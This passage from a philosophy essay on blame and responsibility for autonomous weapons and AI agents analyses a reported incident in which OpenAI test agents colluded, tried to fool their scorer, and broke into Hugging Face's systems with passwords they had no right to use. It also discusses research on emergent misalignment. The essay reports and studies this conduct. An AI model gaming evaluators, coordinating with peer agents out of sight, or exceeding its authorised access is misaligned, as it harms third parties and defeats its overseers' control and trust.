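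*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal too. It defends the view that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only ideal soldiers would do better in this respect, and even they might be the worse choice if the weapons saved more lives. This is a good reply if the weapon has no reasons of its own, but it fails for the indiscriminate drone if that drone has desires, because the drone can then act for the wrong reason.

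Another difficulty is that nobody expects a cruise missile to have good motives. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon *chooses* whom to kill. They accept that this commits them to an objection to landmines that can distinguish soldiers from civilians which doesn't apply to landmines that blow up whoever steps on them. The first kind might still be better overall, because it would kill fewer civilians. They regard their objection as a serious reason against autonomous weapons, which other reasons can outweigh but better engineering can't remove.

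Two of them, Jenkins and Purves, later rejected a related argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that sending machines to kill people shows a lack of respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016) denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted weapons in the respect or disrespect they convey. This is consistent with their earlier objection, which concerns the reasons for which the weapon selects a target, but that objection must then rest entirely on the weapon's power to choose.

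### Good intentions and poor eyesight

If blame responds only to the will, we seem to have nothing to hold against the careful drone. Madigan (2023), in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility*, argues that praise and blame also respond to *competence of will*, how skilfully an agent translates its will into action.

Madigan keeps the will the same and varies the skill. Two actors care equally about a play and try equally hard, but one performs superbly and the other fumbles his lines. The audience admires the first and is annoyed with the second. To show that the audience isn't just responding to results, Madigan imagines an American football player whose terrible kick is heading wide until a hawk catches the ball and drops it between the posts. His team wins, but it would be odd to praise him for it.

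Competence seems to matter in moral cases too. Pierre, in *War and Peace*, tries to improve the lives of the peasants on his estates, but his reforms are so badly managed that the peasants end up working harder. Madigan thinks we should pity him, not admire what he did. Professor Chaos, in the cartoon *South Park*, tries to ruin his town by swapping the knives and forks in restaurants. He has plenty of ill will, but laughter seems a better response than indignation.

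These examples give less reason to blame the careful drone than they might seem to, because in both of them incompetence takes away praise or softens blame. Madigan accepts that resentment and indignation are appropriate only if the agent shows ill will or too little good will, and the careful drone may show neither. A closer comparison is his example of an engineer who miscalculates whether the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* will work in cold weather. The engineer may care a great deal about the astronauts and still blame himself when the shuttle explodes. Madigan thinks the same self-blame would make sense if the shuttle had carried only robots on a purely scientific mission, so it needn't be *moral* blame. If he is right, it can be appropriate to blame the careful drone for performing poorly, but not to resent it.

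Some philosophers deny that this is really blame. Madigan suggests that we react this way because we depend on working together, and so care whether others do their part well. That would explain why a soldier who relies on the drone might be angry with it. He might also be angry with a rifle that jams, but a rifle has no will to carry out. Competence of will requires a will, so even this weaker kind of blame applies to the drone only if it is trying to do something.

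Whether the farmer's death was due to incompetence also depends on how sure the drone was. By the same arithmetic as for the court's algorithm, a drone that counts killing a civilian as nine times as bad as letting a fighter escape will fire only if it is more than 90% sure that the man is a fighter, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. A drone that counts them as equally bad will fire if it is more than 50% sure. If the careful drone was 95% sure because the pipe looked exactly like a launcher, its only failing was poor recognition, but if it was only 55% sure, it didn't care much about sparing civilians after all. An army could truthfully say that both drones were trying to avoid civilian deaths.

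### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He pointed out that machines that learn can behave in ways their makers and users can neither predict nor control. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, such a machine may cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In "Killer Robots" (2007), Sparrow applied this to war. His example is an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers couldn't have predicted it, and the commanding officer didn't choose the target. Sparrow thinks we can't hold the machine responsible either, because that would involve punishing it, and it can't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody be responsible for the deaths. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, disagrees, arguing that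 our moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for any wrongful killing by such a weapon.

If the indiscriminate drone is blameworthy in the attributability sense, we can fittingly condemn at least its conduct. But this usually adds little, because an army that releases a drone whose only aim is to kill people has almost certainly done something terrible itself. It is harder to find a culprit when careful people deploy a careful drone that makes an unpredictable mistake, but that drone has no bad will to condemn either. Attributability helps most in the less common case where a drone started out careful and, through learning that nobody could have foreseen, came to want only to kill.

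Even then, the farmer's family would want things that the drone can't give them. Punishing it would be pointless if Sparrow is right that it can't suffer. Compensation takes money, and List has suggested that an AI system could have assets or insurance to pay for the harm it caused, but somebody would have to provide them. People can be compensated without settling whether a robot can be ruthless, as when an American jury awarded $10 million in 1983 over a killing by a robot, according to a newspaper story cited in Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021).

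The family would also want an explanation. Tigard thinks that existing accounts of responsibility already allow us to hold machines responsible in some ways, and that whether there is a gap depends partly on where we choose to direct our responses. Altehenger and Menges describe one of his proposals, technological answerability, in which engineers would design systems that can explain their behaviour to users. The careful drone might report that it had classified the pipe as a launcher with 95% confidence. This would be useful, but the family still wouldn't know why anybody thought 95% was good enough, or why the drone was flying over a village. Tigard grants that these mechanisms fall short of the responsibility we ascribe to people.

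Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, similarly distinguishes answering for something from giving a detached report of it, as an eyewitness might. He thinks the trouble with AI is that *too many* people have to answer. Under what he calls strict moral answerability, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong.

His main example is a lorry driver who takes every care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. Shoemaker holds that the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener replies that it would be callous of the driver to dismiss it as bad luck and walk away. He borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it favours. A father who was supposed to take his children to the beach today, but can't, has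 a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had an obligation to avoid hitting people, and having failed to meet it, he has an obligation to face the child's parents, explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

With a machine, many people can be in the driver's position at once. Kiener imagines Carol, who designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, who fits tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. The software wrongly classifies a gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up and skids. Neither Carol nor Dan would have caused the crash alone, but both must answer for it. In Kiener's view, adding more people doesn't excuse anyone, although a person who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer. That obligation doesn't extend to the designer of a backup system that would have caused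 the crash if Dan's work hadn't done so first, because that designer caused nothing.

The people who trained the drone to recognise weapons, tested it, and sent it to the village would therefore all owe the farmer's family an answer. This is a humane result, but it doesn't refute Sparrow, because Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, not blameworthiness. Sparrow could agree that everyone owes the family an explanation and still say that nobody is to blame. Kiener also recognises a practical problem. If forty people each truthfully say that they did their best, the family may feel that nobody has answered them.

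Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, grants that responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they threaten anything we should value. Gogoshin thinks we should resist the urge for retribution, even though many people fear that the public will lose faith in the law if it can't punish anyone after a disaster. Gogoshin also thinks our practices of praise and blame were deeply flawed before AI. On this view, those practices are most valuable for encouraging responsible behaviour, which reduces harm, and for getting people to take responsibility, and machines don't endanger either of these. Gogoshin thinks we should worry more about how moral decisions get made, and about the people and agendas behind AI.

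Almost nobody minds the opposite gap, which supports this view. Purves and colleagues note that if nobody is to blame for a weapon's mistakes, there may also be nobody to praise when it performs admirably, and they think this "merit gap" seems much less serious. Perhaps the responsibility gap troubles people mainly because they want somebody to suffer for the harm. But Kiener's example of the lorry driver suggests that they also want acknowledgement, which they can value without wanting retribution.

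A person could provide it by voluntarily taking responsibility. Gogoshin discusses Elinor Mason's argument that people can become responsible for things they didn't fully control, such as the effects of their biases, by taking responsibility for them. An officer might do this for the drone's mistake. But Mason limits the idea to an agent's own actions and thinks its value lies in personal relationships. The officer has no relationship with the farmer's family, and it isn't obvious that the drone's mistake is his action.

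### Blaming a machine that isn't blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges approach the problem from the other end. Instead of asking whether AI systems are blameworthy, they ask what blame does for us, and whether it could still do it if its target were a machine. They set retribution aside, both because they see nothing good in harming the guilty for its own sake and because blame probably wouldn't harm a machine. They think several other functions remain:

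- **Protest.** By blaming someone, we put it on record that nobody should treat people that way. We can protest against what slaveholders did although they are long dead, so the target needn't understand or respond.
- **Signalling.** If a robot waiter served white customers first, blaming it would show the other customers that we object to racism and are on their side.
- **Conversation.** Even if the machine can't discuss what it did, blaming it can start a discussion among people about how such machines ought to behave.
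- **Changing behaviour.** A machine could learn to recognise blame and treat it as feedback, without the defensiveness or weakness of will that get in the way when we blame people.
- **Managing relationships.** If a machine that plans a household's staffing starts to neglect the job, its owners can trust it less and rely on it less.

They conclude that we have a reason to blame AI systems whether or not the systems are blameworthy, although other reasons may outweigh it. One important objection to blaming people who aren't blameworthy is that it hurts them unfairly, but this objection doesn't apply to a machine that blame can't hurt.

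The last two functions provide the weakest support, because it isn't clear that they require blame. People stop relying on a toaster that burns bread without blaming it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that useful military robots will need to interpret and respond to human blame, since they are certain to make mistakes. This may be good engineering, but if the aim is only to correct the robot, a button for reporting mistakes might work as well as indignation.

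In the podcast episode *Should We Blame AI?*, Cokelet discusses the argument and objections to it with Pamela Hieronymi. Her view that attitudes embody answers to questions suggests a serious objection. If you resent the drone on the farmer's behalf, you think, roughly, that it showed him ill will or disregard. The good your resentment would do is no evidence that this is true, just as a prize for believing it is raining is no evidence of rain. People could act as if they blamed a drone they thought innocent, but then they would be like the manager who scolds a blameless employee to please a customer. Strawson had a similar complaint about philosophers who defended blame only by its usefulness.

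Altehenger and Menges can accept much of this. They distinguish blame that makes sense from blame that is fully appropriate, which must also be fitting and deserved. But the objection causes trouble for the functions of blame. They say that blame is an informative signal because it is nearly automatic and so hard to fake. If people blamed machines because they had read that it was useful, their blame would be neither automatic nor hard to fake.

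Protest has a similar problem. Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. Protesting against the car makes sense because its priorities are objectionable, as the indiscriminate drone's are. The careful drone has good priorities but poor vision, and it is hard to see what a protest against it would be about. We could protest against the decision to use it, but that would be a protest against the army. So although Altehenger and Menges don't want to rely on AI systems being blameworthy, protest seems to work best when the machine has something like a bad will.

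The most common worry is that blaming the machine will protect the people behind it. Altehenger and Menges make three replies. The reason to blame a machine can be outweighed, so sometimes we should blame only the designer or the company. Sometimes no human being is blameworthy, so there is nobody to protect. And sometimes blaming the machine is worthwhile even if it distracts from the real culprit, for example when he isn't there and the victim needs to see at once that somebody is on her side.

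The third reply is least convincing in war, where the people who deployed a weapon are usually far away and have good reason to avoid attention. An army spokesman who condemned a "rogue drone" would signal his concern for civilians while drawing attention away from those people. But refusing to blame machines doesn't guarantee that blame will go to those who made or used them. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that an AI couldn't be at fault, many of them shifted some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user.

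The value of blaming the drone depends largely on whether the blame is accurate. If the drone was indiscriminate, calling it ruthless leads to the question of who gave it that goal or failed to notice that it had acquired it. If it was careful, calling it ruthless is false and distracts from more useful questions, such as who set the level of certainty required before it fired.

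## Language-model agents: what, if anything, they want

The stories about Tesber and the drones stipulate what each machine wants. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators had to infer from the agents' records what the agents were trying to achieve.

Each agent ran on a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, and could operate a computer. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without free access to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about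 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use didn't allow an attack. They soon worked out how to produce the flag anyway. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up this check, and the flag the agents already had would have passed.

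METR had AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time and label their apparent reasons. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
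| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nobody had time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The same analysis assigned each agent a main motive, which was understanding the scorer for around 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions in its own technical report. On either account, most of the agents seem to have wanted a passing score, whether or not they earned it in the intended way.

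Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might give the group useful information about the scorer, and in their reasoning they described this as helping their "peers". Others were more cautious. Agent 49903 had thought of a way to send the group information about the scorer after an agent had submitted its answer. Shortly before submitting its own answer, it removed the device it had set up because the device might have made it fail.

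### Ill will, indifference or neither

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article also suggested that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. METR's later investigation is evidence against that suggestion. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR found no case in which one concluded that it was an intended part of the test. So they don't have the excuse of ignorance, unlike the driver who didn't know about the kitten.

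There is little evidence that the agents had ill will in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense. They harmed Hugging Face as a means to something else, much like the psychopath who breaks a cashier's arm for beer money. Indifference better describes an agent that knowingly breaks into someone else's systems to pass a test. In one respect, the agents are better candidates for blame than Tesber. Tesber's story doesn't make clear what the taxi understands about the man in the road, whereas one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure.

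A few of the agents showed some restraint. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and refused to join in. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the "huge ethical risks", though it went on using passwords it had no right to use. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access to something), and the email was never sent.

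If we measure concern as Arpaly does, by what it takes to overcome it, these agents cared a little about the people affected, but most didn't care enough to give up on the test. They may instead have learned that certain kinds of act are forbidden, without caring about anyone. Such agents were unusual. METR found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what agents did, and that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and none tried to.

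A missing desire explains an act only if the agent could easily have had it. OpenAI later found that running the agents with the standing instructions and software of its ordinary products could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So there does seem to be a nearby world in which they behave well. But better behaviour under instruction doesn't show that they would care about Hugging Face. They might avoid the attack only because they want to obey, like the man who relieves suffering because his grandmother approves of it. In that case, the finding doesn't show that they could easily have had good will.

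Whether the agents were indifferent on Shoemaker's account depends on whether they have emotions. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others, but a network trained on human writing would probably produce such words whether or not it felt anything.

OpenAI's own will is a separate matter. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive says he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. This doesn't rule out carelessness. According to OpenAI, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test on June 27, about two weeks before the break-in, and advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

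### Network, character or system

So far, "agent" has meant whatever METR was counting. But at least three things could be the agent in a case like this:

- **The trained network.** This is the language model itself, which can run in thousands of places at once.
- **The character.** This is the helpful assistant, or the member of a team of hackers, that the network's text presents.
- **The system.** This is the network together with the goals, memory and tools it has on a particular occasion. *The Shadow Self* (2026) uses "agent" in roughly this sense, with a language model as the core that reasons and makes decisions.

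If the network is the agent, only two agents attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI says two models were involved. In that case, the sacrifices some made for "peers" were largely for other copies of the same network. If the system is the agent, there were about 700 agents, and one could really lose its chance of passing so that another might succeed.

Whether the agent is the whole system or only the network also affects which of its desires are intrinsic. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people mostly set the goals of current AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and plans. An agent might be instructed to capture a flag, for example. If the agent is the whole system, these instructions are part of it, so it may pursue the flag without any further goal and thus want it intrinsically. If the agent is the network, the flag is one of countless things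 it would pursue if asked. What it wants intrinsically, if anything, is then something more general, such as to follow instructions or to get a good score.

The character is harder to assess. We could say that it wants whatever the text presents it as wanting, but an actor who plays Iago doesn't want to ruin Othello. A model that only wrote a story about hacking could be excused on the same grounds. A model whose words are commands that a computer carries out could not, just as an actor who really stabbed a colleague couldn't excuse himself by saying he was in character.

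The system seems the best candidate to judge for the break-in, because what happened depended on its task, the messages it had read and the tools it could use. The network is a better candidate for traits that appear across many tasks, such as persistence. OpenAI says, for example, that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. A persistent network is likely to produce indifferent systems when people give it goals without a reason to respect limits, but persistence doesn't make the network itself indifferent to Hugging Face.

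### Desires in a model that has stopped learning

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that systems of this kind, which they call language agents, have desires according to most theories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident combines a language model with a written description of its goals and a record of its experiences. The model searches the record for relevant memories, draws general conclusions from them and makes a plan for the day. One resident, whose description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and adjusted its plans accordingly.

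Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentence in the resident's description disposes it to bring about a party, so on a dispositional theory the resident wants one. It also wants one on views that ascribe whatever desires best explain an agent's conduct, because nothing except the party seems to connect all its conversations. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of the same kind, because the agents kept trying to beat the scorer for days and came up with other approaches when one failed.

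Theories that tie desire to feeling give a different result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that if desire is a disposition to feel pleasure and AI systems can't be conscious, language agents have no desires. Against this account of desire, they point out that we can imagine someone who is moved by duty but takes no pleasure in it. This shows at most that desire doesn't require pleasure. The dutiful person is presumably conscious, so the example leaves open whether desire requires consciousness. Their other example is more relevant to that question, because if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

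The reward theory of desire raises a different problem because it requires a working learning system. Developers usually stop training a language model before they test or release it, and its connections stay fixed from then on. A model frozen in this way no longer produces learning signals, so it seems to have no intrinsic desires. Arpaly and Schroeder proposed the theory before such models existed, so this is an inference from their theory. If it is right, and if the network was frozen during the test as usual, then the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted nothing and, on the desire-based account, were not capable of indifference.

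OpenAI describes an agent that, during training, found a way to copy the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and received a reward that made such behaviour more likely. Suppose another agent did the same thing, for the same apparent reasons, an hour after training ended. It would be odd if only the first agent wanted to succeed.

A defender of the reward theory could reply that a frozen model acts out of habit. But habits are usually rigid, and the agents at Hugging Face invented new methods in a situation they had never encountered. A better reply might be that a desire can survive while the learning system is inactive, as a person's desires presumably survive a general anaesthetic. But an anaesthetised person still has her learning system, while the system that trained the model belongs to the developer and may never run on that model again.

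The model also learns in a looser sense while it works, by noting what has succeeded and acting on its notes. If this counts as learning from reward, the system may have desires that the network lacks. But this kind of learning need not involve the sort of signal that Arpaly and Schroeder describe, and it is doubtful whether a note saying "this worked" is a reward or just information. A theory that made everything depend on this question would no longer reflect our reasons for caring what an agent wants. The frozen model seems to count more against the reward theory than in favor of the agents' innocence.

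### Coherent choices and weak incentives

If the network has desires of its own, it should have preferences that persist from one task to the next. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues try to measure such preferences by asking models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then looking for a single ranking that fits all the answers. They assign each outcome a number, its utility. The further apart two utilities are, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher one. Suppose a model chooses A over B 76% of the time, and B over C 76% of the time. If its answers are equally noisy for every outcome, it should choose A over C about 92% of the time. If it usually chose C over A, it would have no stable ranking.

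*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models. It finds the same pattern when models choose between real tasks, but also cites research that found only moderate coherence. Mazeika and colleagues also found signs that models value some outcomes as means to others. If a model values an outcome only as a means, it has no intrinsic desire for that outcome.

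Coherent answers don't show that a model is motivated by what it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out how seven models ranked different outcomes. These rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prize was sometimes an outcome the model had ranked highly, such as saving lives in a particular country, and sometimes one it had ranked near the bottom. Other language models judged the work without knowing about the prizes.

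If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, their work should have been better when they could win one. But it was judged better only 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because their work won 76.8% of comparisons after an explicit appeal for effort. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no such consequence. This suggests they were not ignoring everything they read about prizes, which makes it less plausible that they just didn't believe in them.

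Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, are more willing to speak of motives. They asked five models, all much older than the current ones, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. When a model rated the same task twice, its two ratings were closely correlated (0.88 on average). Given a choice between two tasks, models tended to choose the one they had rated higher. Higher ratings also correlated with better overall performance (0.33 to 0.41).

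The link with performance may arise because the models were rating how well they could do each task. They gave high ratings to tasks like explaining code and low ratings to ones like counting to a billion. Nahum and colleagues also varied the motivation while keeping the task fixed. Telling a model its work was meaningless made the work worse, while encouragement and promises of reward had mixed effects. A promise of money did make a model more likely to choose a task. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's result fairly well, in that incentives can affect what models say and choose without improving their work.

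A model's preferences also depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that context changed the preferences of five models much more than incidental rewording did. All five shifted towards countries in the Global South when the task was to write for a video blog, and towards the Global North when the prompt was supposedly neutral. A bare question is also a context, so we shouldn't treat the neutral answers as what the network really wants. These results support the view that the system has a more definite set of desires than the network does. They don't show that the network has none, because people also express different preferences in different company.

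### Training a model to be malicious

Research on emergent misalignment bears more directly on ill will. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits the finding to Betley and colleagues and reproduces it by training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

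Someone who recommended reckless investments, told lies and gave harmful advice on other subjects would probably strike us as malicious, but the model may have learned to present a malicious character, as a novelist can, without having any stable aim of hurting people. In the same experiment, the researchers adjusted the network's internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. This raised the honesty score above its original level and reduced the share of misaligned answers to between 21% and 24%. So the lies and the other bad answers seem to have something in common, which might be a character or an aim.

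The details count against a single aim of doing harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, with models behaving much worse on some questions than on others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) discusses earlier research in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. The paper adds that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

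On a dispositional theory, a model with ill will would have to be disposed to do whatever it believed would cause harm, including things that looked harmless. A tendency to give bad answers would not be enough. We could test for this disposition by giving the model a task in which honest advice would hurt someone and a lie would protect them. A model that wanted to hurt the person should tell the truth, while one that had only learned to sound wicked might lie.

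### Choosing and keeping commitments

A more basic objection is that a language model never chooses anything. It assigns probabilities to what could come next in the text it receives, and the computer then usually draws one of the more likely continuations at random. A random draw isn't a decision, and nothing in the process gives the model the commitments that responsibility may require.

The randomness in a model's output doesn't determine whether the model makes choices. A developer can remove the random draws by having the model always produce the most likely continuation, and it may then do much the same things.

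The agents at Hugging Face seem to have free will by List's three conditions. They acted on goals, they had alternatives (as the agent that refused to join in shows), and their actions depended on those goals. List mentions that Martela has already argued that agents built on language models have a functional kind of free will. But List describes free will as something people often consider a precondition for responsibility, so an agent could have it and still lack something else that responsibility requires.

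The objection about commitments is more serious, and it is strongest against the network, because what the network writes in one conversation doesn't bind it in the next. But within a single run, the agents seemed very much to make and keep commitments. They promised each other to leave shared files alone, asked for permission and often respected a veto. One agent, pressed by another to go through with a risky experiment, reasoned that its "gut" was against the experiment but that it would honour its word. Other agents relied on these promises, and the agents that made them sometimes acted on them to their own disadvantage, which is some reason to think they were more than imitations of promises.

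Fleig-Goldstein offers a way to test for commitments without first finding beliefs inside a network. Attempts to find such beliefs have had limited success, partly because the detectors often fail on simple changes such as negating a sentence. Fleig-Goldstein takes a commitment to be more than a tendency to conform. A person can be committed to doing something about climate change while admitting that she does too little, as long as she accepts criticism and is prepared to do better. The test is whether an agent has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity, the ability to keep pursuing an aim as well as one's limits allow by changing strategy when those limits change. A driver with worsening eyesight shows that she is committed to safety if she slows down and stops driving at night.

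The agents at Hugging Face arguably had this capacity when it came to beating the scorer. Several that were running out of time stopped trying to pass and ran experiments that might help the others. The agents were much less resourceful about staying within the rules. An agent committed to the rules might have reported that its task was impossible or submitted an honest failure. Instead, one noted that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

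Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by the conditions under which it gives way, so these agents' commitment to the rules was very weak. As with Tesber, having no such commitment would count against holding an agent accountable. The agents that hesitated before attacking Hugging Face would therefore be more accountable than those that attacked without considering whether to. On the desire-based account, the second group is worse, because their conduct shows even less concern for others.

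### When a stated reason is one the agent acts on

On judgment-based accounts, the will consists of what an agent treats as a reason, which can differ from what it says, as with Smith's egalitarian who distrusts a stranger because of his race. The moral reasons that language models state fluently may therefore not show what they treat as reasons. Fleig-Goldstein cites a criticism by Millière that current training gives models only "shallow alignment", such as a habit of repeating phrases about safety, without the ability to reason about conflicts between norms. Zhou and Ackerman cite several studies in which models endorsed one position and acted on another.

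An agent acts on a stated reason if that reason makes the right kind of difference to what the agent does. By this standard, the agents' excuse that their tasks were impossible was probably sincere. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Time may explain some of this difference, because agents with hard tasks work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the discussions anyway.

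The moral reasons the agents stated usually made no visible difference to what they did. The agents may still have given those reasons some weight, since a consideration can count for something and be outweighed. A better test would give agents tasks they could solve honestly, but more quickly by breaking into someone else's systems. An agent that took the slower route without being told to would be treating the other party's interests, or at least the rules, as a reason. If it took the slower route only when someone mentioned the rules, that would be evidence of obedience.

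Models can also act on moral reasons that they don't state. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models' writing got worse when it was for harmful causes, even though nobody asked the models what they thought of those causes and the researchers excluded outright refusals. This looks like reluctance to help with something bad, which a judgment theorist could count as treating the harm as a reason. But the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect might be left over from a habit of refusing.

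If responsibility requires answerability, as Smith thinks, it also matters whom we can ask. A language model will readily explain any decision, and an agent that is still running can explain its own. Once the run is over, the best we can do is start the same network again and show it the record. Unless the network itself was the agent, it would then be using the record to explain another agent's decisions. METR couldn't do even this with the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI said the model was no longer available, even to OpenAI's own researchers.
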